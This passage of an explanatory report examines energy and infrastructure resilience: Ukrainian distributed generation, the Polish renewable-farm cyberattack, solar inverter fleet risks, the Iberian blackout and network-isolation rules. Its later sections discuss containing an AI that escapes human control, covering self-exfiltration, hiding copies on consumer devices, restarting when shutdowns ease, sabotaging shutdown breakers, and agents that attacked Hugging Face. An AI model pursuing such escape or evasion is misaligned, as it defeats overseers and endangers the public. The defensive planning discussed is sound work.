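| Summer | About 36 hours | Indefinitely |

The formula ignores energy lost in the battery and the time of day when the outage starts, but it shows how much the clinic gains by switching off nonessential equipment. To run everything for almost four winter days, the clinic would need a battery more than six times as large. A small diesel generator could instead cover the essential equipment's winter shortfall of 16 kWh a day with about 6 liters of fuel daily, so 200 liters would last about a month. The clinic also has to check its peak demand, because a pump or an X-ray machine may briefly draw far more power than the average and overload the inverter even when the battery is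 full.

### Small generators in wartime Ukraine

Ukraine has tested distributed energy under sustained attack. Before 2022, it had about 38 GW of capacity that operators could turn up on demand, according to the IEA. Russia has since occupied or bombed much of it. Russia damaged around 8.5 GW between October 2025 and February 2026 alone, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Ukrainians freeze, donated energy equipment sits unused* (2026).

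Ukraine responded in part by building small gas-fired plants, including cogeneration units, which supply heat as well as electricity. It had about 1.8 GW of them by July 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *About 1.8 GW of distributed gas generation installed in Ukraine* (2026). Another 247 units were under construction, averaging just over 2 megawatts (MW) each. Battery capacity had grown more than 300-fold in a year, to over 600 MW. The country also had about 7.3 GW of solar power, but solar supplies little electricity on winter evenings.

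The IEA argues that small gas plants and wind turbines are harder and more expensive for Russia to attack than large power stations. If the 8.5 GW that Russia damaged had been spread across 2 MW units, Russia would have had to hit about 4,000 of them. Baran's assumption holds here because the attacker needs another missile or drone for each extra target.

In Kyiv, generators and mobile boilers kept critical facilities running during the winter of 2025–26, but homes had no guaranteed backup, according to UNN's *Kyiv on the brink of resources*. An attack on January 24 left almost 6,000 high-rise buildings without heating. Pumps stopped lifting water to the upper floors, and pipes froze and burst. Poland sent the city 130 generators with a total capacity of 2,376 kW, about as much as one of the new gas units. At about 18 kW each, they could power clinics like the one above, but not a district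 of tower blocks.

Small plants could not replace nuclear power either. In October 2026, Ukraine's three working nuclear stations produced more than 55% of its electricity. Olena Pavlenko, head of the energy think tank DiXi Group, said distributed generation "will not be enough to cover the needs" of Kyiv, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine races to secure energy supplies ahead of winter* (2026).

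That month Russia hit all three of Kyiv's large combined heat and power plants, yet the city avoided a total blackout. In UNN's *Strikes on three combined heat and power plants*, the energy expert Mykhailo Honchar credits high-voltage lines from distant nuclear stations and alternative routes through the grid. Imports had also helped the country through the previous winter. According to Green Deal Ukraina's *Lessons from last winter*, imports rose from an average of 775 MW to over 1,700 MW after Ukraine raised its price caps in January. That is nearly as much as all the small gas plants could produce at full output. A well-connected grid with large power stations did at least as much to keep Kyiv supplied as local generation did.

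Those connections are also targets. In November 2026 President Zelensky said that Ukraine was generating more electricity than it used, but that strikes on substations and lines were causing severe shortages in Kyiv and other regions, according to Outlook India's *Russia's Target Is More Than Electricity*. This is the situation in which a small plant is most valuable, provided it is located where its power doesn't have to cross the damaged part of the grid.

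Installing the equipment proved harder than obtaining it. The Kyiv Independent found that donated generators had stood unused for years because of complicated plans, safety rules, and a lack of money and specialists. In January, energy minister Denys Shmyhal told parliament that Ukraine had added 762 MW of distributed generation in 2025, up from 225 MW in 2024, and needed another 2.2–2.7 GW in 2026, Interfax-Ukraine reported. He named Kyiv among the worst performers. Between March and July, the regions commissioned only 389 MW of gas generation under their resilience plans.

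The new plants also depend on gas, and a thousand gas engines on one pipeline network can stop together if the supply is cut. Russia hit oil and gas facilities 17 times in one week of October, according to the Kyiv Independent. Mixing gas with batteries, solar panels and stored diesel reduces the risk of losing all power at once.

### The attack on Polish wind and solar farms

An attacker working through computer networks can hit many sites without needing a missile for each one. On December 29, 2025, during snow and freezing weather, intruders struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant serving nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national team that responds to computer attacks, describes the aim as purely destructive and compares the attacks to arson.

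The intruders damaged equipment connecting the farms to local grid operators. The operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept producing electricity. CERT Polska says the intruders had enough access that they might have been able to interrupt production, but that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilized the Polish grid at the time. This conflicts with the digital affairs minister's early statement that Poland had come "very close to a blackout", quoted in The Record's *Poland says it repelled major cyberattack on power grid, blames Russia*. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* (2026) puts the affected capacity at about 1.2 GW, less than half of what the European grid lost in 2023 without shedding any load. CERT Polska's analysis is more convincing than the minister's remark, although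 a larger attack on the same kind of equipment could have ended differently.

The farms shared several weaknesses. All of them guarded their networks with the same make of device, which allowed remote login with only a password. Much of the control equipment still had its factory password. Companies in the industry also commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen login may open many farms. The intruders automated at least part of the destruction. The thirty sites therefore gave far less protection than thirty sites without shared weaknesses would have.

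Small differences did protect some equipment. Where a site's control computer had a different administrator password, the intruders tried to break the password, failed, and left the computer undamaged. Polish grid companies also take a precaution that, like a different password, doesn't involve building a new power plant. They usually require farms to communicate with them over simple serial links, which makes it harder to use a farm as a route into the grid company's own network.

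At the large heat and power plant, security software blocked the destructive program, even though the intruders had gained extensive access. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes another attack, in which intruders shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. They got in through a private mobile network whose settings let any connected device communicate with any other, a mistake CERT Polska found to be common in Poland. The plant's operators reacted quickly, and customers didn't lose their heat, but many wind and solar farms have no staff on site to do the same.

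### How much solar power an attacker would need

Published estimates of how much solar power an attacker would have to control to harm Europe's grid range from 3 to 10 GW. DNV estimates that a compromise of 3 GW could have significant implications. The security company Forescout cites previous research estimating that it would take 4.5 GW, less than 2% of Europe's solar capacity, to pull the grid's frequency down to 49 hertz. Experts quoted in DW's *How hackers could take down Europe's power supply* (2025) say that a serious impact would take 6 to 10 GW.

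These estimates describe different degrees of harm, so they don't necessarily contradict each other, but nobody can safely test them on the real grid. Grid operators in continental Europe keep about 3 GW of fast reserves, enough to cover the sudden loss of two very large reactors, which may be why the lowest estimate is near that figure. DNV describes a worse attack than switching panels off, in which inverters abruptly change their reactive power together. This would make the voltage swing and could cause other generators to disconnect. DNV could not establish how well existing safeguards would counter this, and it withheld the details of its simulations for security reasons.

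Solar panels also usually produce less than their rated capacity. An attacker who controlled 10 GW of panels might be able to switch off 6 or 7 GW around midday in June, but nothing at night unless the same inverters also managed batteries.

Several manufacturers could reach enough equipment. Assuming each had remote access to 70% of the inverters it had sold, DNV calculated that seven could each manipulate more than 10 GW in Europe. Huawei alone shipped 114 GW of inverters to Europe between 2015 and 2023, about a third of the total. The calculation is deliberately pessimistic. Some manufacturers restrict what their staff can do remotely, and operators of large solar farms usually end the manufacturer's direct access once the farm is running, though they still rely on the manufacturer for software updates.

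Breaking into devices separately would achieve much less. Forescout found about 35,000 solar devices worldwide that anyone could reach directly over the internet, 76% of them in Europe, according to PV Tech's *Is Europe ready to tackle solar cybersecurity risks*. Even if each European device controlled 20 kW, four times the capacity of a typical small rooftop system, the total would be only about 0.5 GW.

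### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

A grid can also collapse without an attacker. On April 28, 2025, a cascade of failures lasting about 90 seconds cut all power to mainland Spain and Portugal. Spain took 16 hours to restore its supply and Portugal took 12, according to Digital Substation's *How a 90-Second Cascade Blacked Out the Iberian Peninsula* and its companion article. The Spanish government's inquiry found no evidence of a cyberattack.

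The final report, by a 49-member panel, appeared in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary from the association of Europe's grid operators, attributes the collapse to many interacting factors, including oscillations and gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power. The voltage rose quickly and generators disconnected one after another. A grid with enough generation to meet demand can still fail this way if too few generators help hold the voltage down.

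The blackout started a political argument over Spain's reliance on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear plants (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026). The panel did not blame any single technology. It did find a weakness in small solar installations, according to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*. These installations can be sensitive to high voltage even when the main transmission network is within its voltage limits, and manufacturers' data showed that many inverters switched off for this reason during parts of that day. Digital Substation adds that grid operators had poor information about what distributed generators were doing.

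The inverters had different owners but similar protection limits, so one rise in voltage could switch off many of them. This is a common-mode failure caused by a safety rule. Germany had found years earlier that many of its solar installations would all disconnect if the grid frequency reached 50.2 hertz, and it had to change the settings on hundreds of thousands of them. Staggering the limits, or having inverters reduce their output gradually, avoids a sudden loss of power.

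Small generators can also be part of the remedy. Before the final report came out, the think tank Agora Energiewende argued that renewable plants could have helped to stabilize the Spanish grid but that technical rules kept them from doing so. Agora favors a faster move to renewables, so it isn't neutral, but it cites Ireland, Denmark and South Australia, where wind and sun regularly supply more than 70% of the power at a given moment. Their grids use fast-acting batteries and other equipment to do some of the work of heavy rotating generators.

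When the grid went down in Spain, ordinary rooftop panels had to stay off even though the sun was shining, unless the household also had a battery and an inverter able to form its own small grid.

### Local control and cloud control

Whether solar power helps against an attack depends on whether it can run without the grid and without its manufacturer's servers. An installation may be able to do one but not the other.

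| Installation | If the grid fails | If an intruder seizes the manufacturer's cloud account |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panels, managed from the cloud | Switches off | Intruder can use it to disturb the grid |
| Ordinary panels, managed on site | Switches off | Keeps running while the grid does |
| Panels and battery that can island, managed from the cloud | Keeps running | Intruder may switch it off or drain the battery |
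| Panels and battery that can island, managed on site | Keeps running | Keeps running |

A home battery sold as protection against blackouts can fail its owner if an intruder takes control of it through the cloud. DNV notes that technicians can configure an inverter on site, with a computer or its built-in controls, so the cloud is convenient but not physically necessary. German wind farms kept running in the spring of 2022 when the turbine maker Nordex and the service company Deutsche Windtechnik cut their connections to them after attackers broke into both companies.

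Few owners of small solar installations choose to disconnect them from the internet. DNV estimates that more than 90% of home and small business systems are online, partly because some manufacturers limit the warranty on offline systems. Disconnected inverters also miss security fixes, and their owners can't earn money by adjusting output when the grid needs help. Grid operators want more remote control as solar power grows, and a recent German law extends it to installations as small as 100 kW. The Iberian blackout strengthens the operators' case for monitoring small generators, but they can receive measurements from an inverter without being able to control it.

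European policy deals mainly with who holds the controls. DNV recommends allowing only companies in the EU, or in countries with comparable security, to control large fleets. An expert group advising the European Commission went further in October 2026, urging restrictions on high-risk suppliers' parts and software in every part of the solar market, including small plug-in systems, according to pv magazine's *EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers* (2026). Like the EU's funding restrictions, such rules would change who holds the control points without removing them. Lithuania instead limits remote control itself. According to the IEA, its limits have applied to existing installations since May 2026, and some installations need new equipment to comply.

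Inverters could also limit how fast they carry out remote commands. If a fleet with 10 GW of output switched off at once, the loss would be about three times Europe's fast reserves. If each inverter instead reduced its output gradually over an hour, the grid would lose about 170 MW a minute, and operators would have time to start other plants and cut the fleet's connection to the cloud. The inverters would still need to respond instantly to their own measurements of voltage and frequency. The limit on remote commands would have to be in a component that software updates can't change, because an intruder who controlled the update server would otherwise remove the limit first.

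## Could essential services run with their networks cut off?

An inverter that ignores sudden remote commands is a small example of a fallback. Fallback rules specify what equipment and staff must still be able to do when their usual systems fail or can't be trusted. Most deal with storms, breakdowns and crime, but they also matter for AI takeover, since an attacker can't use a network to seize a service that runs without it. A government trying to stop a rogue AI might also have to cut networks or shut down data centers, and it is unlikely to do so if hospitals and food shops would stop too.

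| Rules | Who must comply | Length of outage | Plan for an intelligent attacker? | Independent backup? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-1 rule for power grids | Operators of high-voltage grids | None, since supply should continue | No | Not in its software |
| EU directive on critical entities | Organizations that governments name in 11 sectors | No fixed length | Yes for sabotage, while another law covers hacking | Not specifically |
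| EU rules on financial firms' technology | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Two hours for clearing houses | Yes | Yes, when restoring data |
| Offline card payments in Sweden | Banks, card companies and shops selling essentials | Up to seven days | No | No, the same cards and tills |
| Australia's CI Fortify guidance | Nobody, since it is advice | Three months | Yes, including foreign states | Yes |

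### Power grids, banks and shops

The N-1 rule requires a grid with N components to stay within safe limits after losing any one of them, such as a line, a transformer or a power station. Operators simulate each loss in turn, and in North America they must repeat the assessment at least every 30 minutes. After a real failure, they have to adjust the grid so that it could survive another.

A grid with 10,000 components has 10,000 single failures to check but about 50 million pairs, so operators check only the pairs likely to fail together, such as two lines on the same towers. An attacker could choose any other pair. European rules also don't require the grid to withstand a sudden loss of more generation than its fast reserves cover, and several inverter manufacturers have remote access to more generation than that.

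The rule works only while operators know the state of their grid. In August 2003, alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stalled without anyone noticing. The server running it failed, and the backup server, which took over the same stalled program, failed 13 minutes later. Staff missed a series of line failures that grew into a blackout affecting about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

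The EU's directive on critical entities covers energy, transport, health, drinking water, food and six other sectors. Governments had until July 2026 to name the critical organizations in these sectors, which then have about ten months to prepare for disruption and recovery, for example by arranging alternative suppliers. The organizations must plan for sabotage and terrorism as well as floods. But the directive doesn't specify how long a hospital or a waterworks should be able to run without electricity or data. Most of the deadlines fall in 2027, so it's too early to judge the results.

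The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied stricter rules to financial firms since January 2025. They must keep a register of their technology suppliers, plan how they would leave any supplier that supports a critical function, and test their continuity plans every year. The most important firms must also have testers attack their live systems at least every three years. A firm that restores data on its own systems must use systems that are physically and logically separate from the original ones. Clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a financial trade, must recover critical functions within two hours.

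Planning to leave a supplier is easier than leaving one overnight. In November 2025 European supervisors designated 19 technology suppliers as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If one of those three failed for a month, many firms would start their exit plans at once, and most would probably try to move to the other two. Firms don't publish the results of the mock attacks. In a 2024 exercise, before DORA applied, the European Central Bank asked 109 banks how they would recover from an attack that had damaged their core databases, and 28 of them carried out a recovery test. The ECB concluded that banks had plans but still needed to improve them.

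Few people in the Nordic countries carry cash, so a communications failure could stop them from buying food. Sweden's central bank set a July 2026 deadline for enabling people to buy food, medicine and fuel by card during an outage of up to seven days. The chip in the card checks the PIN, and the shop's terminal stores the payment and sends it to the bank later. Nobody checks the balance at the time of purchase, so a customer could spend the same money twice. The scheme allows some overdrafts so that people can still buy food. Norway requires most shops to accept cash, and Finland passed a law in 2022 to create backup accounts in case a bank's own systems fail.

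Offline card payments work without a connection, but they still need a working till. In July 2021 criminals spread ransomware (software that locks up data until the owner pays) through a program that technicians use to manage computers remotely. The Swedish grocery chain Coop had to close about 800 shops because its tills stopped working, although the banks and card networks were still working. Eurasia Review's opinion article *When Digital Trust Fails, Society Still Has To Function* warns that other backups can have the same problem. A second communications link may check logins with the same compromised provider as the first, and a second control room may use the same software supplier.

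### Isolating a utility for three months

Australia's guidance comes closest to what a defense against a hostile AI would need. *CI Fortify* (2025), from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, encourages operators of critical infrastructure to prepare to cut vital systems off from the internet and all other networks for three months while still delivering critical services. It also encourages them to prepare to rebuild those systems quickly. The agency counts a service as critical if Australians need it to survive, or if it supports national security and economic stability. The guidance is mainly about operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers.

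More detailed advice followed in July 2026. Agencies from New Zealand, Britain and the United States also took part, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on isolating vital systems*. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) often uses "must", but only for best practice, so operators who ignore it break no law unless national rules require them to follow it.

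An operator first finds the smallest set of systems that can deliver the service. It then sets a target based on what its most important customers need, such as a certain number of megawatts or gallons of water a day. Next it maps every connection into those systems, including suppliers' remote access, cloud services and links to other utilities.

The hardest part is probably removing hidden dependencies. Control systems often share login servers, address lookup, security certificates, clocks and backups with the company's office network, so disconnecting the two can stop the equipment that the disconnection was meant to protect. The Australian Signals Directorate tells operators to build local replacements inside the control network. The two networks should share no switches or computers, and nobody should be able to control the backup generators from the office network.

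Operators can disconnect in stages. In the agency's example of an electricity company, staff first lose remote access from home, then from the office. The company next cuts the links between its office and control networks, then its less important links to other control networks, and finally all remaining links. It decides in advance what would trigger each stage. The agency recommends keeping a paper copy of the plan and testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only some may miss dependencies. Once isolated, the operator has to keep checking that nobody has restored a connection, because an intruder who controls the network's management tools could restore one without touching a cable.

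There seems to be no public record of a utility running without its networks for three months as a test, but real attacks have forced companies to work without theirs. In December 2015 hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. More than two months later the control centers were still not fully working, so three months is a reasonable target.

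The Norwegian aluminum company Hydro disconnected its worldwide network after a ransomware attack in March 2019. It ran many plants by hand, though one of its main divisions initially managed only about half its normal output. Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, shut down its pipeline for about five days in May 2021 as a precaution after ransomware hit its office computers. It might have kept pumping if it had had a tested way to isolate the pipeline's controls from those computers.

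Dubber and Lazar recommend "analogue redundancy" for the same reason, to limit the damage an escaped cyber weapon could do. A breaker that a person can close by hand doesn't depend on software, but it does require someone who knows how to use it. The Ukrainian companies had crews with that knowledge. A utility that has automated its substations and let its crews go may have nobody who can operate the breakers by hand.

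The Australian Signals Directorate's notice *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems* lists advanced AI among the things strengthening attackers. Isolation should work well against an AI that gives orders from a data center, because most control equipment couldn't run a large model locally. It works less well if the intruder left behind a program on a timer before the network was cut off. The guidance therefore pairs isolation with rebuilding, which requires clean copies of the software. Isolation also doesn't fix a flaw shared by every utility that uses the same make of controller.

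A utility cut off from networks still needs fuel, chemicals, repair firms and incident responders, and the agency expects operators to compete for them in a crisis. Isolation can also shut out legitimate monitoring, maintenance and emergency coordination, according to Eurasia Review. The agency accepts that physical isolation may be impossible for a utility whose sites are far apart and depend on a phone company's lines. It advises treating those lines as hostile and encrypting everything sent over them. Encryption stops an intruder from forging commands, but it would not help if a government shut the lines down.

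### Shutting down infrastructure to contain an AI

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers what governments could do once an AI is operating outside human control. He says an advanced AI needs data centers, networks, robots, factories and electricity to operate worldwide. To contain it, governments would have to deny it enough of these to stop it from acting freely, even if it survived somewhere.

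He distinguishes accidents from deliberate resistance. In an accident, such as many AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow, breaking the connections ends the problem. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers designed to reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. An AI that is working against people will adapt, so he recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity. Each step would need authorization from more senior officials than the last, and would stay in force until they had verified that the threat was gone.

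| Class | Against a hostile AI | For an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no significant limits on infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve |
| 1: significant limits | Cutting networks, denying it computing power, acting with other countries | Emergency shutdown orders, splitting up national networks |
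| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down electricity and production | Coordinated shutdowns across many countries |

Class 0 measures disrupt at most a single data center. Class 2 measures would probably harm billions of people by interrupting medicine, food and water, so Gruetzemacher reserves them for when people are about to lose control permanently. The best time to act is what he calls the self-exfiltration window, a short period after an AI escapes but before it spreads beyond a few identifiable computers. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that people could easily miss this window, since OpenAI didn't recognize its own agents until a week after Hugging Face had cut them off.

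The next step after containment is threat neutralization, which means getting rid of the AI before anyone restores service. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that hides pieces of itself on consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when reports suggest that governments are relaxing the shutdown. His surest remedy is to leave some of the measures in place indefinitely or replace the affected equipment, but he thinks governments are unlikely to do this unless the disaster is nearly existential. Whatever they choose, a shutdown could outlast the seven days covered by Sweden's offline payments, and possibly the three months covered by CI Fortify.

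Gruetzemacher therefore wants two kinds of preparation. One relies on physical and mathematical limits instead of on outsmarting the AI, so containment stays possible however capable the AI becomes. For example, robots' hardware would stop them from working without regular authorization from people. Large power plants would have a physical shutdown that no one could bypass by computer alone, and two people would have to authenticate in person to restart them.

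The other kind would help a country survive containment. It has the usual aims of emergency planning, such as keeping food, medicine and electricity flowing and the government functioning, but for the whole country at once. A hospital with a microgrid and locally stored records would help whether the outage was caused by an AI or by an official trying to stop one.

### Feeding people during a shutdown

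Gruetzemacher considers food the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people in a catastrophe. He cites Jehn and colleagues, who modeled how a worldwide loss of infrastructure, for example from cyberattacks, would affect the food supply. He also cites work on nuclear winters and other disasters that block sunlight. Factories and networks might still function in those disasters, so not all of the solutions in that work apply to a loss of infrastructure.

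*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) estimates how far yields of corn, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall if electrical infrastructure failed worldwide. Industry could no longer make the fuel, fertilizer and pesticides that modern yields depend on. In the first year, with farmers rationing existing stocks, yields would fall by 15–37%, depending on the crop. Once the stocks ran out, the drop would reach 35–48%, and up to 75% in some of the most industrialized farming regions. Most African countries would lose less because their farmers use less of these supplies.

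These results come from a statistical model of a disaster worse than most shutdowns would be. If a government cut networks for two weeks, crops would be fine, but moving, cooling and selling food would be difficult. ITPro's *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance* reports that attackers recently spoiled food at European supermarket chains by tampering with refrigeration. Even a store that can take payments offline needs cold storage and a delivery system that can take orders by telephone or on paper.

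Gruetzemacher says that no country has acted on this research, but some prepare for emergencies anyway. Finland has long kept several months' worth of grain in reserve, Sweden advises households to be able to manage for a week, and the EU recommends 72 hours. But the grain has to reach a mill with electricity and then a shop. If households have food for three days and the plan for resuming deliveries takes ten, the reserve doesn't help them during the week between.

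### Would leaders act, and would an AI hold back?

Gruetzemacher claims that preparation makes leaders more willing to order a shutdown when they need one. The logic is simple. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, e the chance that a shutdown would work, L the loss if the AI succeeded and C the cost of the shutdown. Shutting down is worthwhile if

p × e × L > C, or p > C ÷ (e × L)

Suppose an AI takeover would do 50 times as much harm as a shutdown, and a shutdown has a 50% chance of preventing the takeover. Leaders should then order a shutdown if they think the alarm is at least 4% likely to be real. If preparation halves the harm a shutdown does, the threshold falls to 2%.

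False alarms complicate this. A monitoring system might catch every real emergency and raise a false alarm on only one day in a thousand. If real emergencies happened once a century, it would still produce about 36 false alarms for every real one, so each alarm would have a 2.7% chance of being real. That is high enough for a well-prepared government to act on, but not for an unprepared one. The prepared government would then shut down its networks unnecessarily about once every three years. If L is the loss of humanity's future, the threshold falls so low that almost any alarm would justify a shutdown, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to a formula. Someone who wanted to hurt a country could also fake an alarm.

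A real case gives the claim about leaders some support. Governments and companies around the world took websites offline on October 22, 2026, after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. They were willing to disconnect as a precaution, presumably because most could manage without a website for a while, but they might not do the same with a payment network.

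Automatic circuit-breakers remove the need for a politician willing to order a disconnection, but they need a reliable trigger. US stock exchanges halt trading when the market index falls by 7%, and did so four times in March 2020. Nobody has a comparable threshold for a loss of control over AI. Automatic disconnection can also spread a failure, as it did when generators disconnected one after another during the Iberian blackout.

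Gruetzemacher says he leaves out how anyone would detect an incident or verify that it was real. This is a serious gap, because he requires "extremely high-confidence verification" for Class 2 measures while admitting that it may be unlikely to come quickly. He suggests setting the threshold for each class at roughly the damage that the containment itself would do. A patient AI would try to do very little visible damage until it was ready, so it could stay below that threshold for a long time. He also acknowledges that the boundaries between classes are vague and that he does not address international coordination. His framework consists of categories and arguments, with no estimate of what any shutdown would cost or how often it would work.

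Gruetzemacher's claim about deterrence is weaker. He argues that a society able to survive a shutdown can credibly threaten one, which would make an AI planning a takeover less sure of succeeding. This requires an AI that plans ahead, believes the threat and loses something by waiting or failing. Gruetzemacher notes that it doesn't apply to accidents. It also wouldn't have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face if they were only trying to understand how a test scored them. An AI that did plan ahead might respond by hiding longer or by disabling the means of shutdown first. Gruetzemacher also thinks that a system expecting its developer to replace it soon might take large risks anyway. Preparation is probably more useful after an attack begins than as a deterrent.

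A system that could shut down a country's networks would be one of the most valuable targets in that country. An AI or a hostile state that captured it could cause the disaster that defenders were trying to avoid. Gruetzemacher says that a circuit-breaker should disconnect networks by default if someone compromises it. An AI then couldn't keep itself running by sabotaging the breaker, but anyone able to sabotage it could cause a shutdown.

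Dividing the authority reduces both dangers. If a shutdown needs approval from three of five officials, an attacker has to capture three of them to either order or block it. This helps only if the officials don't all confirm the order through the same login system. Hand-operated switches at each data center would be even harder to capture remotely, but using them all together would take longer. Shutting down the whole internet would be much harder, but few of these measures depend on it.

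### Britain's preparations

Britain has begun to plan for this kind of emergency. On October 12, 2026, the Cabinet Office said in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. The same day, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that ministers were developing plans with the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. He wants the government to be able to find out quickly what has gone wrong, contain it and support the people affected. He described these as first steps, and his statement doesn't mention cutting networks or closing data centers.

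The most developed part of the program aims to prevent break-ins. In two trials, officials used AI to find and deal with 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* quotes Narayan as saying that a government monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. This work makes an attack less likely to succeed, but it doesn't help a hospital whose network is already down.

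Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, objected that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on AI developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. A week later the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help it learn how AI security incidents happen, Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports. The new clause would let the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, Jack Miller explains in *Cyber security*. Miller works for HelmGuard, which monitors AI agents, so he has an interest in stricter rules. But he reports that when an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

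The bill also brings data centers under its security rules and requires operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. These rules should help officials learn of an incident sooner and find out whom to call, but they don't by themselves give anyone the authority to switch off a data center.

Some members of the House of Lords have called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, according to Kelly (2026), *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies* reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, has proposed powers to direct AI companies and restrict access to their models in a crisis. The government rejected a "kill switch" amendment from Lord Clement-Jones. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t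 contain AI incidents* reports its argument that Britain can't simply turn AI off, and that blocking models at home wouldn't stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere. Narayan similarly said in his October 12 speech, published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, that openly distributed models make it impossible for a country to be "an isolated island".

This is a good argument against relying on a switch to prevent AI incidents but a weaker one against having a switch to contain them, since a government could still want to stop an AI running in a British data center, whoever built it. In the TechRadar opinion article, an executive at a data-analysis company would rather organizations knew which accounts and network paths each agent can use, so that they could revoke access to one system without stopping the rest. That would be a Class 0 measure and much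 cheaper than a shutdown. It would work against agents like those that entered Hugging Face if somebody noticed them in time, but it wouldn't be enough against an AI that had already copied itself to computers its pursuers didn't know about.

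## What does dispersion cost, and when is it worth paying for?

A utility that prepares to run alone for three months has to buy local servers, stock spare parts and keep crews it rarely needs. Most organizations share as much equipment and expertise as they can because it saves money. Dispersion reduces those savings and sometimes security as well.

### Why sharing is cheaper

Suppose 100 towns each use 10 megawatts (MW) of electricity on average, with a standard deviation (the typical swing around the average) of 1 MW. If each town runs alone and keeps spare capacity equal to three standard deviations, the towns need 300 MW of spare capacity in total. If they share one grid and their swings are independent, a rise in one town's demand often cancels a fall in another's. The standard deviation of their total demand is √100 × 1 = 10 MW, so 30 MW of spare capacity gives the same protection.

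A heat wave raises demand everywhere at once, so the real saving is smaller. For n towns with standard deviation σ and a correlation ρ between any two of them,

shared reserve = 3σ × √(n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

With a correlation of 0.3, the 100 towns together need about 166 MW, still little more than half of what they would need separately. A town that disconnects from the grid only in an emergency keeps most of this saving, because it needs local capacity for its essential equipment but not for its highest demand.

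Equipment that rarely runs is expensive for what it produces. *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), an annual comparison by the investment bank Lazard, divides a US power plant's lifetime cost by its lifetime output. Electricity from a new gas "peaker", which runs only when demand is high, costs $144–276 per megawatt-hour. A combined-cycle gas plant, which uses fuel more efficiently and runs far more often, produces it for $51–129.

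### The price of local electricity

Solar power is much cheaper in large installations. *US Solar Market Insight* (Davis, Leyva Martinez and colleagues, 2026) puts the average installed price in late 2025 at $3.39 per watt on homes, $1.72 on commercial sites and $1.18–1.35 in solar farms. At those prices, the home systems that Americans installed in 2025 cost about $9.5 billion more than the same capacity in solar farms would have.

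The gap is wider for the electricity itself. In 2024 Lazard estimated that home solar cost $122–284 per MWh, three to four times its range for solar farms (pv magazine, *Lazard says fossil fuel costs double that of utility-scale solar*, 2024). One reason is that solar farms can turn their panels to follow the sun. *U.S. Utility-Scale Solar* (Seel, Mulvaney Kemp and colleagues, 2025) found that 99% of the large projects completed in 2024 did this. Lazard's figures leave out what rooftop panels can save on long-distance power lines, so they somewhat overstate home solar's disadvantage.

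The extra money often buys little resilience. In 2024 only 8% of new home solar systems outside California came with a battery, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *U.S. Distributed Solar and Storage* (2025), and most of those without one would switch off in a blackout. Adding a battery raised the median price by $1.70 per watt, or about $12,000 for a typical 7.2-kilowatt system. Commercial sites look like a better compromise. Their panels cost 27–46% more per watt than a solar farm's, while home panels cost at least 150% more. Equipping a school or a supermarket to run without the grid would also serve many more people than equipping one house.

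Buying batteries from trusted suppliers can also be expensive. BNEF, an energy research firm, put the worldwide benchmark for a four-hour battery project at $78 per MWh in 2025, a record low. Lazard puts the US range for 2026 at $210–292 per MWh, up from the year before, and attributes the rise to tariffs that cut access to cheap Chinese cells. The two firms use different assumptions, so tariffs explain only part of the gap.

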